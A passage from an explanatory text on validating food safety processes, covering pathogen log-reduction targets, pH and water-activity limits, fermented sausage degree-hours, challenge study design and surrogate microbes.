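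Most commenters had accepted 5 logs for meat patties and argued that 5 would be enough for whole cuts too. One based this on the 240 reading and a safety factor of 100, which comes to 24,000 cells per square centimeter, or 4.4 logs. But a serving is larger than a square centimeter. On FSIS's assumption about thickness, a 143-gram portion contaminated at that level would hold 3.4 million cells, and a 5-log process would leave about 34 of them alive. FSIS made a different objection, that a hundredfold safety factor was arbitrary, whereas a confidence bound at least reflects the known error in the measurement.

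The same commenter pointed out that the bacteria are on the outside of a roast, which gets hotter than the inside. FSIS cited Goodfellow and Brown's dry-roasting result and a similar one by L. C. Blankenship, whose roast reached 147.5°F in the center and still had living *Salmonella* on its surface.

### Botulism, juice and almonds

Other foods have other targets, and not all of them come from a survey of raw material.

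Makers of low-acid canned food work to a 12-log reduction of *Clostridium botulinum* spores, known as the 12D rule. The conventional D-value for these spores at 121°C (250°F) is 0.21 minutes, so

12 × 0.21 = 2.52 minutes

at the coldest point in the can. With a z-value of 10°C, the same reduction at 111°C would take about 25 minutes. If every can held one spore, 12 logs would leave a living spore in one can out of a trillion. If every can held 1,000, it would be one in a billion. The rule grew out of experiments that Esty and Meyer published in 1922, in which they heated as many as 60 billion spores at once. That is 10.8 logs, so even this experiment stopped short of 12. The margin makes sense for a hazard that can kill from a single can, since a surviving spore can grow in a sealed can at room temperature and produce toxin. Canners usually heat for longer still, because some of the bacteria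 that spoil food form spores tougher than those of *C. botulinum*.

The Food and Drug Administration's 2001 juice rule requires processors to reduce the most resistant pathogen likely to occur in their juice by 5 logs. The rule followed outbreaks from unpasteurized juice, including a 1996 outbreak of *E. coli* O157:H7 from apple juice. The federal advisory committee on microbiological criteria had recommended either a 5-log reduction or a process that kept the yearly risk of illness below 1 in 100,000 for someone drinking 100 milliliters a day. The committee stated the tolerable risk explicitly, as a risk of illness rather than a count of surviving microbes.

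The target for almonds is a 4-log reduction in *Salmonella*. The Almond Board of California, an industry body, asked for the requirement after outbreaks in 2001 and 2004, and the Department of Agriculture put it into force in 2007. Surveys had found *Salmonella* in about 1% of 100-gram samples of raw almonds, usually only a few cells per sample. If 100 grams of almonds contain three cells, a 4-log reduction leaves a survivor in about three such samples out of 10,000. Growers may still sell small quantities untreated, directly to consumers. This exemption is a policy choice, since the bacteria on those almonds are no easier to kill.

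### From prescribed times to performance standards

In the 1970s and 1980s, FSIS wrote times, temperatures and humidity for cooked beef into its regulations. Plants had to follow them, and inspectors could compare a plant's records with the regulation, so neither had to know how many bacteria the cooking killed.

The 1999 rule replaced these instructions with performance standards, though it still required a cooking step. FSIS expected poultry processors to be the first to use this flexibility, so that their products would lose less weight in the oven. It had planned to keep the old tables in the regulations as "safe harbors", methods that it would automatically accept. Commenters objected that inspectors would be reluctant to accept anything else, and that plants would stop analyzing their own hazards. FSIS moved the tables into a guideline, Appendix A, but still considered a plant's process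 validated if the plant followed them exactly. It also amended them, changing the holding time for beef at 145°F from "Instantly" to four minutes, which FSIS thought most roasts would get anyway because of their size.

A plant that uses the tables needs little scientific evidence of its own. It writes their conditions, including those for humidity and warm-up, into its HACCP plan and shows that it meets them. FSIS doesn't ask it to state which log reduction it achieves. But the plant depends on FSIS to keep the tables sound. After FSIS revised them in 2021, plants using the older versions had until December 14, 2022, to switch or find other scientific support, according to an FSIS notice to its inspectors.

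A plant that designs its own process has to state its target reduction, have evidence that the process achieves it, and run the process under the same conditions as in that evidence. For plants not yet under HACCP, the 1999 rule also required written approval from a process authority. FSIS defined this as a person or organization with expert knowledge of process control and the relevant regulations, and declined to specify qualifications. FSIS also proposed that these plants hold their first batches and test them until they were 95% confident of meeting the standard, but it dropped this after commenters objected to the cost. One commenter argued that such tests could be falsely reassuring, because the process has to work on meat far more contaminated than an everyday sample.

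Under this arrangement the inspector's job is partly clerical. Two commenters doubted that inspectors were qualified to judge a process authority's work, and FSIS replied that it didn't intend them to do so. Its training module, *Lethality, Stabilization and Multiple Hurdles* (2021), teaches inspectors to verify that a plant has support for its process. An inspector can notice that a study used a humid oven and the plant has a dry one, but judging the quality of the study is mostly up to others.

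Some commenters wanted to go further and let each plant set its own standard. FSIS said this wouldn't provide enough accountability. It also considered dropping the fixed log reductions and stating the requirement purely as a probability of survivors, but decided that most plants could never do the research needed to show they met it.

### When 5 logs is enough

Probability still matters in the alternative that the rule allows to the fixed log reductions. FSIS calls this an "alternative lethality", and it is usually a smaller log reduction. Under the 1998 technical paper, a process qualifies if the chances of survivors are no higher than those in the 7-log column above. A poultry plant that could show that its worst raw meat held 375 *Salmonella* per gram, a hundredth of the FSIS worst case, could meet this with a 5-log cook. The plant would have to justify that starting level with scientific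 data, not just statistics, and ensure that it wouldn't change.

Plants can also add the reductions from separate treatments, such as a 3-log antimicrobial spray followed by a 4-log cook. FSIS wants evidence for the combination, because the spray might leave the surviving bacteria more heat-resistant, and bacteria might grow between the steps.

For shelf-stable meat, such as meat preserved mainly by drying or fermentation, FSIS recommends a 5-log reduction and asks for no extra justification. It does so because, in a *Salmonella* risk assessment completed in 2005, it estimated that lowering the target from 6.5 to 5 logs would cause more illness from other cooked meats but not substantially more from shelf-stable ones. FSIS lists storage and growth among the factors that mattered. In terms of the ICMSF inequality, survivors don't multiply in a product that is too dry or too acidic for growth,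 but a few cells in moist sliced beef can become many if the refrigerator is too warm.

The standard for meat patties is harder to explain. The regulations require a cook that achieves a 5-log reduction, such as 41 seconds at 151°F, even though patties are neither shelf-stable nor obviously cleaner than a roast. In 1999 FSIS concluded from its surveys of ground meat that a higher figure might be necessary and promised to propose one. FSIS's *Performance Standards for the Production of Processed Meat and Poultry Products* (2001) proposed standards for all ready-to-eat meat and poultry. Twenty years later the agency's guideline still gave 5 logs for patties, and its targets for cooked meats outside the regulated categories were only recommendations.

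For any other cooked meat, a plant that wants to use 5 logs has to supply additional support. It can buy raw material that a supplier has tested or treated, with documents for each lot, or it can survey its own raw material. The survey has to show that less than 0.01% of the raw product contains more than 10 *Salmonella* per gram. At 10 per gram, 100 grams holds 1,000 cells, and a 5-log cook leaves an expected 0.01 cells, far below the 0.5 that FSIS accepted for its worst-case poultry. FSIS removed detailed instructions for such a survey from the guideline in 2021, partly because it wasn't aware of any plant that had done one.

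## How do limits on pH and water activity work?

Cooking makes a roast safe by killing *Salmonella*. Pickled cucumbers and dry salami rely largely on conditions in which bacteria can't multiply. Their critical limits are values of pH, which measures acidity, or water activity, which measures how much water microbes can use. Most of these limits prevent growth or toxin formation without reliably killing anything. They are therefore based on a growth boundary, the most acidic or driest condition at which anyone has seen a microbe grow, rather than on a D-value multiplied by a number of logs. Food that starts with 100 *Salmonella* per gram might still contain dozens per gram weeks after it meets such a limit.

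Growth limits suit bacteria that cause harm only after multiplying. *Clostridium botulinum* and *Staphylococcus aureus* are the main examples, because both make toxins in food. Growth limits offer much less protection against microbes that can infect a person even in small numbers.

### The two scales

pH is the negative logarithm of the concentration of hydrogen ions, in moles per liter:

pH = −log₁₀[H⁺]

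Each one-unit drop in pH means a tenfold increase in acidity. Pure water has a pH of 7, and raw sausage meat usually starts between 5.6 and 6.0. Acid seeps into bacterial cells, which spend energy pumping it out, and below a certain pH they can no longer grow. Lactic and acetic acid get into cells more easily than hydrochloric acid does, so a pH limit for growth measured with one acid may not hold for another.

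Water activity (a_w) is the vapor pressure of the water in a food divided by that of pure water at the same temperature:

a_w = p/p₀

A food with a water activity of 0.85 brings the air above it in a sealed jar to 85% relative humidity. Salt and sugar bind water and lower the value, so two foods with the same moisture content can have different water activities. US rules classify sausage partly by its ratio of moisture to protein, but FSIS (2023) cautions in its guideline on fermented, salt-cured and dried meat that this ratio doesn't necessarily indicate safety, because it doesn't account for how available the water is.

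To find a growth boundary, researchers prepare batches of broth or food at closely spaced pH or water activity values and keep all other conditions favorable to the bacteria. They add the bacteria, wait for days or months, and check for growth or toxin. The boundary lies between the last batch with growth and the first without. The result is cautious because conditions in real food are usually less favorable. But a negative result applies only to the strains tested and the length of the test.

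### pH 4.6 and *Clostridium botulinum*

Spores of *C. botulinum* survive boiling, and a sealed can gives them the oxygen-free conditions they need to grow. Early experiments generally found that growth stopped around pH 4.7 or 4.8. A limit of 4.6 therefore left a margin of 0.1 to 0.2 units, which means the hydrogen ion concentration at the limit is roughly 25 to 60% higher than at the pH where growth stopped.

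Canners use this limit to decide which foods require the 12-log treatment for spores. Food above both pH 4.6 and a water activity of 0.85 counts as low-acid, and it generally needs that treatment if it is sold in sealed containers at room temperature. Adding enough acid takes a food out of this category. Under the federal definition, quoted in Kimber's *Acidified Foods*, an acidified food has "a finished equilibrium pH of 4.6 or below". It still gets a heat treatment, but a milder one that kills ordinary bacterial cells and leaves spores alive.

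The pH limit of 4.6 leaves no margin for *Clostridium botulinum*, because the Food and Drug Administration's *Bacterial Pathogen Growth and Inactivation* gives 4.6 as the minimum pH at which the most acid-tolerant strains grow. Researchers have even grown the bacterium somewhat below 4.6 in protein-rich laboratory mixtures, possibly because clumps of protein protected it from the acid. The limit has still worked well in commercial canning when the food was at 4.6 throughout.

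### Water activity 0.85 and *Staphylococcus aureus*

*S. aureus* lives in the noses and on the skin of many healthy people, and it tolerates dryness better than other bacteria that cause food poisoning. According to the American Meat Institute Foundation's *Good Manufacturing Practices for Fermented Dry & Semi-Dry Sausage Products* (1997), an industry guide, it can grow at a water activity as low as 0.86 with air and 0.90 without. A limit of 0.85 is 0.01 below the minimum for growth in air and 0.05 below the minimum in a vacuum pack.

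FDA's reference lists a lower minimum for growth, 0.83, and a minimum of 0.85 for toxin production. If those figures are right, a few cells might still multiply in food that meets the limit. The argument for 0.85 is then that the toxin is what makes people ill, and that producing it takes a large number of cells, a million or more per gram according to the American Meat Institute Foundation.

### Combined limits

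Many foods meet neither limit but are still safe at room temperature, because mild acidity and mild dryness together can stop a microbe that would tolerate either one alone. Food scientists call this the hurdle concept.

Before 2005 the FDA Food Code, a model set of rules for restaurants and shops, had no tables for combining the two. NACMCF (2009), the federal advisory committee on microbiological criteria for foods, recounts that the Institute of Food Technologists developed two interaction tables and FDA added them to the Code in its 2005 edition. The first covers food that has been heated to kill everything except spores and then packaged, so that nothing can get back in. In FDA's version, "TCS" means that the food needs time or temperature control for safety, which usually means refrigeration:

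| Water activity | pH 4.6 or less | pH above 4.6 to 5.6 | pH above 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 or less | Not TCS | Not TCS | Not TCS |
| Above 0.92 to 0.95 | Not TCS | Not TCS | Assess |
| Above 0.95 | Not TCS | Assess | Assess |

A packaged, heat-treated spread with a pH of 5.2 and a water activity of 0.94 is neither acidic enough nor dry enough to qualify on one value alone. Together, the two values put it in the middle box of the table, so it can be stored without refrigeration. A food in a box marked "Assess" needs refrigeration until a study shows otherwise.

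The second table covers food that was never heated, or was heated but not packaged. This food may contain ordinary bacterial cells as well as spores, and some of those cells, including *Salmonella*, can grow below pH 4.6. Acidity alone is therefore enough only below pH 4.2. Dryness alone is enough below a water activity of 0.88, which is slightly above the 0.86 at which *S. aureus* has grown. Growth that close to the boundary is very slow, which may be why the limit isn't lower.

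The boxes approximate a boundary that is really a curve. Growth/no-growth models estimate the curve from many trials, each recorded as growth or no growth. A simple version is a logistic regression:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × pH + b₂ × a_w

P is the probability of growth, and the researchers choose the three constants that best fit the trials. Setting P to a low value, such as 1%, gives a line of combinations of pH and water activity along which more acid makes up for more water. Extra terms for temperature, or for interaction between the factors, bend the line.

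The University of Wisconsin's Shelf-Stability Predictor estimates the likelihood that *S. aureus* and *Listeria* will grow at a given pH and water activity. FSIS accepts its *S. aureus* predictions as sufficient support for shelf stability if the product resembles those used to build the model. FSIS also cites a 2015 study by Tilkens and colleagues, which found that *S. aureus* did not grow on vacuum-packed snack sausages with a pH of 5.1 or below and a water activity of 0.96 or less. With air in the package, the water activity had to be 0.92 or less to prevent growth. A combined limit therefore depends on the packaging, and a plant that switches from vacuum packs to ordinary bags may lose its safety margin even if the recipe stays the same.

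FDA has since begun a comprehensive review of the definition that uses the two tables. The reasons listed in its slides on the *TCS Food Definition Review* (2026) include local regulators' requests for clarification and products that don't fit neatly into the existing categories.

### Fermented sausage and degree-hours

To make salami or pepperoni, a plant grinds raw meat with salt, sugar, nitrite and a starter culture of harmless bacteria, stuffs the mixture into casings and keeps it warm. The bacteria turn the sugar into lactic acid, which lowers the pH. Then the plant dries the sausage, often without cooking it.

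The warm stage suits *S. aureus*. It competes poorly with other bacteria in raw meat, but salt and nitrite hold back many of its competitors. A rapid fall to pH 5.3 slows *S. aureus* enough that little growth or toxin formation follows, as long as the pH keeps falling or the plant starts to dry the sausage at a low temperature. In otherwise ideal conditions, *S. aureus* can grow at a pH well below 5.3, but here salt, nitrite and competing bacteria also slow it. So the plant has to limit how long the meat stays warm before it reaches pH 5.3.

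The industry guide does this with degree-hours. Growth of *S. aureus* effectively begins at 60°F (15.6°C), so the plant counts the degrees above 60 and multiplies them by the hours spent at that temperature:

degree-hours = (chamber temperature − 60°F) × hours

The total up to the moment the sausage reaches pH 5.3 must stay below a ceiling, which depends on the hottest chamber temperature used before then:

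| Highest chamber temperature | Degree-hours must stay below |
|---|---|
| Below 90°F | 1,200 |
| 90 to 100°F | 1,000 |
| Above 100°F | 900 |

One of the guide's examples raises the temperature in steps. The sausage spends 10 hours at 75°F, 10 hours at 85°F and 16 hours at 95°F, and then reaches pH 5.3:

(15 × 10) + (25 × 10) + (35 × 16) = 150 + 250 + 560 = 960

The highest temperature was 95°F, so the limit is 1,000 degree-hours and the batch passes. Each additional hour at 95°F adds 35 degree-hours, so the batch would have failed if the pH had taken another hour and a quarter to fall.

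The ceilings are rules of thumb. Sausage in a chamber held at 89°F has about 41 hours to reach pH 5.3, while sausage at 90°F has 33, although *S. aureus* grows at nearly the same rate at both temperatures. The ceilings drop in steps to roughly correct for the disproportionately faster growth of *S. aureus* as the temperature rises.

The guide doesn't state how much growth the ceilings allow, but FSIS assumes no more than 2 logs, a hundredfold increase. Since toxin becomes a danger at about a million cells per gram, that much growth is acceptable only if the meat starts with fewer than about 10,000 cells per gram. Between 1994 and 2002, FSIS tested 3,105 ready-to-eat products for staphylococcal toxin and found none. It attributes this largely to commercial starter cultures, added sugar and better training after outbreaks in the early 1970s.

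### Why regulators asked for a kill as well

In 1994, salami contaminated with *E. coli* O157:H7 made 23 people ill in two US states. This bacterium can cause hemolytic uremic syndrome, which can lead to kidney failure, especially in children. eXtension's *Dry and Semi Dry Fermented and Direct Acidified Sausage Validation*, published by a network of US universities, also describes an outbreak of a related strain, O111, in which 23 patients aged four months to 12 years developed the syndrome.

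Stopping growth offered little protection against *E. coli* O157:H7, which the American Meat Institute Foundation reports can survive for substantial periods at any pH from 3.6 to 7.0. Lowering the pH to 5.3 therefore isn't enough to destroy it, and a plant could meet its degree-hour limit and still ship live bacteria.

In 1995 FSIS therefore gave makers of dry and semi-dry sausage a choice. They could add 7 logs of *E. coli* O157:H7 to their product and show that the process removed at least 5, or they could test finished product under a statistical sampling plan. In 1996 the agency expanded this to five options:

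1. Cook the sausage, for example at 145°F for four minutes.
2. Use a process already validated for a 5-log reduction.
3. Hold and test every lot of finished product.
4. Propose another combination of steps that adds up to 5 logs.
5. Test every lot of raw sausage mixture, and show that the process achieves at least 2 logs.

Today FSIS rejects the third option as support for a process, because tests of finished product don't demonstrate any particular log reduction. It still accepts the fifth, with fifteen 25-gram samples from each lot, but says that option gives less assurance than a 5-log process.

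FSIS's sampling shows the weakness of end-product tests. From 1994 to 2011 the agency tested more than 10,000 samples of fermented sausage for *E. coli* O157:H7 and never found it. In 2011 an outbreak from Lebanon bologna, a fermented beef sausage, made 14 people ill in five states. FSIS concluded that it sampled too rarely to catch infrequent, intermittent failures, and stopped the testing.

Fermentation and drying kill some bacteria, but how many depends on conditions that a pH limit of 5.3 doesn't specify. FSIS cites a 1996 industry task force that fermented thick salami at 90°F. Sausages taken to pH 4.6 or below and then held warm lost 4.72 logs of *E. coli* O157:H7. Those that stayed at pH 5.0 or above lost only 2.87 logs, even after seven days in the warm chamber. At 110°F the reductions were 6.42 and 6.03 logs, so the higher temperature mattered more than the extra acid.

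Similarly, a thin sausage dries to its target water activity sooner than a thick one, so the bacteria in it have less time to die. The two can have the same final reading but very different numbers of surviving bacteria. In 2021, two *Salmonella* outbreaks from Italian-style meats made 34 and 40 people ill, and FSIS found that one contributing factor was reliance on a minimum number of drying days. That minimum had been set to kill *Trichinella*, a parasite, and nobody had validated it for *Salmonella*.

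### Acid adaptation

Bacteria can adapt to acid, much as *Salmonella* adapted to slow heating in the roast beef trials. If the pH falls slowly, cells have time to build up defenses, and more of them survive at the final pH. FSIS therefore treats the time to reach the target pH as a critical operational parameter, meaning that the plant must match the conditions in the study it relies on. A plant that takes twice as long as the study did to ferment to pH 4.8 may get a smaller reduction in bacteria, even though its final readings match the study's.

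Adaptation to one stress can also protect against another. According to FSIS, pathogens that survive fermentation become more tolerant of heat, and *Salmonella* left in a dried product is harder to kill by cooking. Adding up the log reductions from separate studies can therefore overstate the total kill, and FSIS recommends relying on a single study that covers all the killing steps.

### Uneven pH, and why rounding is risky

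A limit has to hold in every part of the food. In a jar of pickles, the brine is acidic from the start but the center of a cucumber acidifies more slowly, which is why the legal definition refers to equilibrium pH. In sausage, a poorly mixed starter culture can leave pockets where little acid forms. Smoke can inhibit fermentation at the surface, and thick sausages warm and acidify more slowly than thin ones. FSIS describes a partial fermentation, in which the pH stalls at 5.4 to 5.6, and an inconsistent one, in which the pH varies between pieces or within one piece. Averaging several readings could hide an inconsistent fermentation.

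Air that is too dry also makes the sausage uneven, because it hardens the outside and traps moisture inside. *S. aureus* tolerates dryness better where there is air, so under the industry guide, plants whose batches exceed the degree-hour limit should sample only the outer eighth of an inch.

Rounding can make the result from even a well-chosen sample misleading. FSIS points out that a difference of 0.1 can matter far more in water activity than in temperature. In air, *S. aureus* can grow only at water activities from about 0.86 to 1. If a plant rounds a reading of 0.94 to 0.9, the recorded value is at the boundary for growth in a vacuum pack, while the true value is well inside the growth range. Rounding to two decimal places can still erase the margin, since 0.854 becomes 0.85.

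pH has the same problem, made worse by its logarithmic scale. A drop of 0.3 units doubles the concentration of hydrogen ions, so a food at pH 4.9 has half the acidity of one at 4.6. In the first Food Code table, a moist food at pH 4.64 needs an assessment before it can leave the refrigerator, but rounding to 4.6 would let it go straight to the shelf. The meter's own error comes on top of this, so a plant that wants to be sure of staying at or below 4.6 has to aim lower.

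## How is a process tested with microbes in the food itself?

In a challenge study, researchers add microbes to a food, put it through the process and count the survivors. This tests whether limits worked out in broth or thin laboratory samples hold in the product a plant sells. Sometimes they don't, as with the roast beef cooked slowly at 130°F.

Beef jerky shows one reason to test in the food itself. Processors dry thin strips of meat in hot air, and evaporation cools the strips while they are wet. Buege, Searls and Ingham (2006), in *Lethality of Commercial Whole-Muscle Beef Jerky Manufacturing Processes against Salmonella Serovars*, ran a smokehouse at 60°C (140°F) with no added humidity. After two hours the strips were as dry as commercial jerky, but their insides had reached only about 53°C, and *Salmonella* had fallen by only about 4 logs, short of the 5 that FSIS suggests for jerky.

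A food's ingredients also matter, since fat, for example, can weaken preservatives such as nisin and sorbate. NACMCF's *Parameters for Determining Inoculated Pack/Challenge Study Protocols* (2009) notes that the two best-known programs for predicting bacterial growth and death rest mainly on data from laboratory broths and gels. The committee would rely on a model alone to settle a safety question only if someone had shown that the model works for that food.

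Researchers add microbes to the food because it may not already contain any. An American Bakers Association protocol for pumpkin pie relied on the microbes naturally present. NACMCF objected that a pathogen missing at the end of such a test may never have been there.

### Designing the study

NACMCF published its protocol in the *Journal of Food Protection* in 2010. The committee was asked for a decision tree, but it found the choices too complex for that format and wrote a list of questions instead.

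Researchers should use the actual food product, with properties such as moisture and pH at whichever end of their normal range favors the bacteria. If a product's moisture varies from 56 to 58%, a heating study should use 56% or less, because bacteria survive heat better in drier food. A growth study should use 58% or more. If production batches reach pH 5.0, the study should use a pH of at least 5.0, and the tested pH becomes the upper limit for the plant.

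The committee recommends using three to five strains, or as many as ten if the strains differ a lot or little is known about them. Before mixing the strains, the laboratory checks that none makes substances that kill the others. To test jerky, Buege and colleagues used five strains of *Salmonella* and, on separate strips, five of *E. coli* O157:H7, including strains from patients and from outbreaks linked to ground beef and salami.

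The test cells should be in the state they would be in when they contaminate the food. Stressing them beforehand doesn't always make the test stricter, because some treatments, including acid stress before heating, can make cells easier to kill.

The liquid that carries the bacteria into the food should be no more than 1% of the food's volume, so that it doesn't change the moisture or acidity. The bacteria go where contamination could realistically occur and where the process is weakest. In a can or a thick roast, the weakest point is usually the slowest-heating one, near the center. The food's position in the equipment can matter too. UC Davis' *Surrogate Organisms for Low Moisture Foods* (2021), a table of published studies, includes one on apple cubes in which the time to a 5-log reduction depended partly on where the cubes sat in the dryer.

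Bacteria may survive or grow best somewhere other than the center of a food. Work in 1978, for example, found bacteria surviving on the surface of dry-roasted beef. Whole strips of jerky carry bacteria mainly on the outside, so Buege and colleagues applied them to both sides of each strip and gave the bacteria half an hour to attach. In a pie, NACMCF would also put some where the crust meets the filling, because conditions there may suit growth better than those in the crust or the filling alone.

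FSIS asks for positive and negative controls. The positive control is inoculated food that skips the killing step, which shows that the bacteria would have survived without that step. The negative control is food without added bacteria, which shows what was already there. The laboratory also has to count the bacteria in the food at the start, rather than calculate the number from the liquid it added. In soft cheese, bologna and ham containing nisin or similar ingredients, *Listeria* counts fell by 0.5 to 2.5 logs immediately after inoculation. A laboratory that calculated the starting number would wrongly attribute this drop to the process.

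The laboratory should analyze at least two samples, and preferably three, at each time point, then repeat the whole experiment with a new batch of food and a new culture. Two such replicates are usually enough if it analyzes three samples per time point, but it should do more if it analyzes only two. Extra samples from one batch can't replace a second batch, because they share any peculiarity of that meat, culture or oven run. In two jerky trials with the same settings, *E. coli* O157:H7 had fallen by 3.9 logs by the end of the humid stage in one trial and by 6.9 logs in the other.

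NACMCF admits that these numbers often come from common practice rather than statistics alone. Where no legal standard applies, it judges a process by the lowest reduction achieved, which should exceed the expected contamination by a margin, often 2 logs.

### How large a reduction can a study show?

A laboratory can't count a fall below its detection limit, so

largest measurable reduction = log₁₀(starting count) − log₁₀(detection limit)

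| Starting count per gram | Detection limit per gram | Largest measurable reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 (7 logs) | 100 (2 logs) | 5 logs |
| 10,000,000 (7 logs) | 10 (1 log) | 6 logs |
| 100,000,000 (8 logs) | 10 (1 log) | 7 logs |
| 10,000 (4 logs) | 10 (1 log) | 3 logs |

NACMCF describes 6 to 7 logs per gram as the typical starting count for killing studies. That starting count is too low to demonstrate the 7-log reduction required for poultry with ordinary plate counts, even if every cell dies.

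The jerky strips started with about 8 logs of each pathogen, and the detection limit was 10 CFU, so the largest reduction the test could measure was about 7 logs. In the trials that began with a humid stage, the final reductions of *Salmonella* were all between 6.1 and 7.2 logs. When no colonies grew, the researchers recorded 9 CFU, one below the limit, so the calculated reduction is a minimum, and the test could not have distinguished a 7-log reduction from a 12-log one.

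Starting with more bacteria lets the test measure a larger reduction, though in some foods the starting count can change how fast the bacteria die. Alternatively, the laboratory can enrich the sample by putting all of it into nutrient broth and waiting, so that even a single survivor can multiply until it is detectable.

Suppose each gram of food starts with a million cells and the laboratory enriches three 10-gram samples in broth after cooking. Together, the samples held 30 million cells before cooking. If nothing grows, the expected number of survivors was probably small but not necessarily zero. When the expected number is m, the chance of finding none is e^(−m), which is 5% when m is 3. The laboratory can therefore be 95% confident that the expected number was below 3. A fall from 30 million to 3 is a 7-log reduction. A single 10-gram sample would support only a 6.5-log reduction. Both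 figures assume that any surviving cell, even a damaged one, would grow in the broth.

Growth studies start with far fewer cells, usually 100 to 1,000 per gram. Too many cells can overwhelm a preservative that would work against realistic contamination, or leave so little room for growth that the food appears to prevent it. Researchers then store the food for at least its shelf life, ideally 25 to 50% longer, and generally accept an increase of less than 1 log. France's food safety agency used a stricter threshold of 0.5 logs for *Listeria*, based on twice the standard deviation between laboratories. NACMCF cites a study in which that standard deviation ranged from 0.17 to 0.45 logs depending on the food, so doubling it would give thresholds from 0.34 to 0.9 logs.

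### Why *Salmonella* stands in for other pathogens

Because FSIS treats *Salmonella* as an indicator for other pathogens in cooked meat, a plant that shows its process kills enough *Salmonella* needs no separate evidence on *Listeria* or *E. coli* O157:H7. FSIS chose *Salmonella* partly because it resists heat, is common in raw beef, pork and poultry, and causes many illnesses, some of them severe. However, a plant can't use *Listeria* data to support a claim about *Salmonella* unless it shows that *Listeria* is at least as hard to kill under the same conditions.

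Heat resistance is the weakest of these reasons, as the water-bath results for *Listeria* showed. Which pathogen survived better in the jerky trials depended on the process. After a humid stage with the wet-bulb temperature at 60°C for ten minutes, *Salmonella* had fallen by 6.2 and 6.7 logs in two trials, but *E. coli* O157:H7 by only 3.8 and 2.2. (A wet-bulb thermometer has a damp cover, so its reading is closer to the temperature of wet meat than an ordinary thermometer's.) Further drying brought both reductions to about 7 logs. But when the researchers dried strips at 51.7°C before raising the heat, *Salmonella* survived better in five of six trials, by less than a log each time. They advised testing both pathogens.

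For raw meat, FSIS wants data on the pathogen the plant is trying to control. The effect of lactic acid and peroxyacetic acid sprays depends on the pathogen and on whether the meat is beef or poultry. A beef plant that relies on lactic acid against *E. coli* O157:H7 therefore needs counts of that bacterium on beef. FSIS expects the other *E. coli* that produce Shiga toxin to respond to the same treatments, so it does not ask for separate data on them.

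Acidic foods may also need a different test organism. For a food with a pH of 4.3 and a water activity of 0.98, NACMCF suggests *E. coli* over *Salmonella* because *E. coli* generally tolerates acid better. A test with *Salmonella* also does not show whether spores would survive the process.

### Harmless substitutes

A laboratory study can't reproduce every feature of a plant's own oven, but FSIS does not advocate introducing pathogens into plants. A plant can instead test its oven with a surrogate, a harmless microbe with similar or greater resistance to the process than the pathogen. Surrogates still require care because survivors could settle in the plant.

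The evidence for a surrogate has to be paired: researchers put it and the pathogen through the same treatment in the same food and compare the reductions. If both die log-linearly, the result depends on the ratio of their D-values:

pathogen reduction = surrogate reduction × (D of surrogate / D of pathogen)

A surrogate with twice the pathogen's D-value shows half the pathogen's log reduction, which is a safe error but may lead the plant to overcook. If the surrogate dies faster than the pathogen, the test overstates the kill and the plant may ship dangerous food.

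Doyle, Lin and colleagues (2007), in *Development of Thermal Surrogate Microorganisms in Ground Beef*, compared the surrogate *Enterococcus faecium* B-2354 with *Listeria* and the unusually heat-resistant *Salmonella* Senftenberg. The surrogate's D-values were 3.6 to 17.7 times as high as the pathogens'. Even at the low end of that range, a process that achieved a 5-log reduction of the surrogate would achieve an 18-log reduction of the pathogen. This is far more than is needed for a burger, so the team also looked at less resistant *Pediococcus* strains.

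### *Pediococcus* in jerky

*Pediococcus acidilactici* is a starter culture for fermented sausage, so meat plants already use it. Buege and colleagues ran it alongside both pathogens in 20 trials. These are some of the log reductions in the finished jerky:

| Process | *Salmonella* | *E. coli* O157:H7 | *Pediococcus* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home dehydrator | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Constant 60°C air | 3.8 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
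| 51.7°C air, then 76.7°C | 4.7 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Stepwise heating to 76.7°C | 6.0 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Humid start, 65.5°C air | 6.7 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Humid start, 87.8°C air | 7.2 | 7.1 | At least 3.2 |

Whenever some *Pediococcus* survived, its reduction was smaller than either pathogen's, though in the dehydrator the difference was only 0.2 logs. The researchers then looked for a cutoff. In 13 trials *Pediococcus* fell by at least 3 logs or disappeared, and in 12 of these both pathogens fell by at least 5 logs. In the other, *Salmonella* fell by 4.7 logs. Both pathogens also fell by at least 5 logs in three of the remaining seven trials. Used as a pass mark, the cutoff would therefore have accepted one process that fell slightly short of 5 logs and rejected three that reached it.

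Detection limits weaken this evidence. The researchers expected *Pediococcus* to be hard to kill, so they put only 3.3 to 4.7 logs on each strip. In one trial it became undetectable, but because the starting count was so low, this proved a reduction of only 2.3 logs. The researchers wanted further work on the starting count and the cutoff before processors relied on the method.

A later University of Wisconsin study by Borowski, Ingham and Ingham (2009) tested ground-beef jerky. FSIS cites it as showing that two *Pediococcus* strains have heat resistance similar to *Salmonella*'s and can be used in validation studies. These strains give a smaller safety margin than the 2006 culture did, so a plant can't apply a cutoff set for one strain to another.

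### *Enterococcus faecium* on almonds and other dry foods

For almonds, the usual surrogate is *E. faecium* NRRL B-2354, the strain from the ground beef work. *Quantifying the Performance of Pediococcus sp. (NRRL B-2354)* (Jeong et al., 2011) compared the surrogate with *Salmonella* Enteritidis PT 30, a strain linked to an almond outbreak, on almonds heated in moist air. (*Pediococcus* is an older classification of the surrogate.) In treatments predicted to achieve a 3-log reduction, the surrogate's average reduction was 0.6 logs smaller than *Salmonella*'s, and at a predicted 5 logs it was 1.4 logs smaller. A process that reduces the surrogate by 4 logs therefore probably reduces *Salmonella* by more than 5 logs, above the legal minimum of 4.

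That margin doesn't hold for every dry food. The UC Davis table includes a 2016 study by Fudge and colleagues in which the D-values of *E. faecium* were a tenth of *Salmonella*'s. By the formula above, a 5-log reduction in the surrogate would mean only a half-log reduction in *Salmonella*.

*Pediococcus* is also an unreliable substitute for *Salmonella* in foods where researchers haven't tested it. Deen (2018) found that one strain died at about the same rate as *Salmonella* in toasted oat cereal at 85 to 95°C and in peanut butter at 63 to 77°C. On almonds at 138°C it died faster than *Salmonella*, so a test using it would have overstated how much *Salmonella* the process killed.

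Changing the treatment can also make a surrogate unsuitable. Canners use *Clostridium sporogenes* in place of *C. botulinum* to test heat processes. For high-pressure processing, NACMCF suggests a different bacterium may be more suitable, because the heat resistance of botulinum spores doesn't predict their resistance to pressure.

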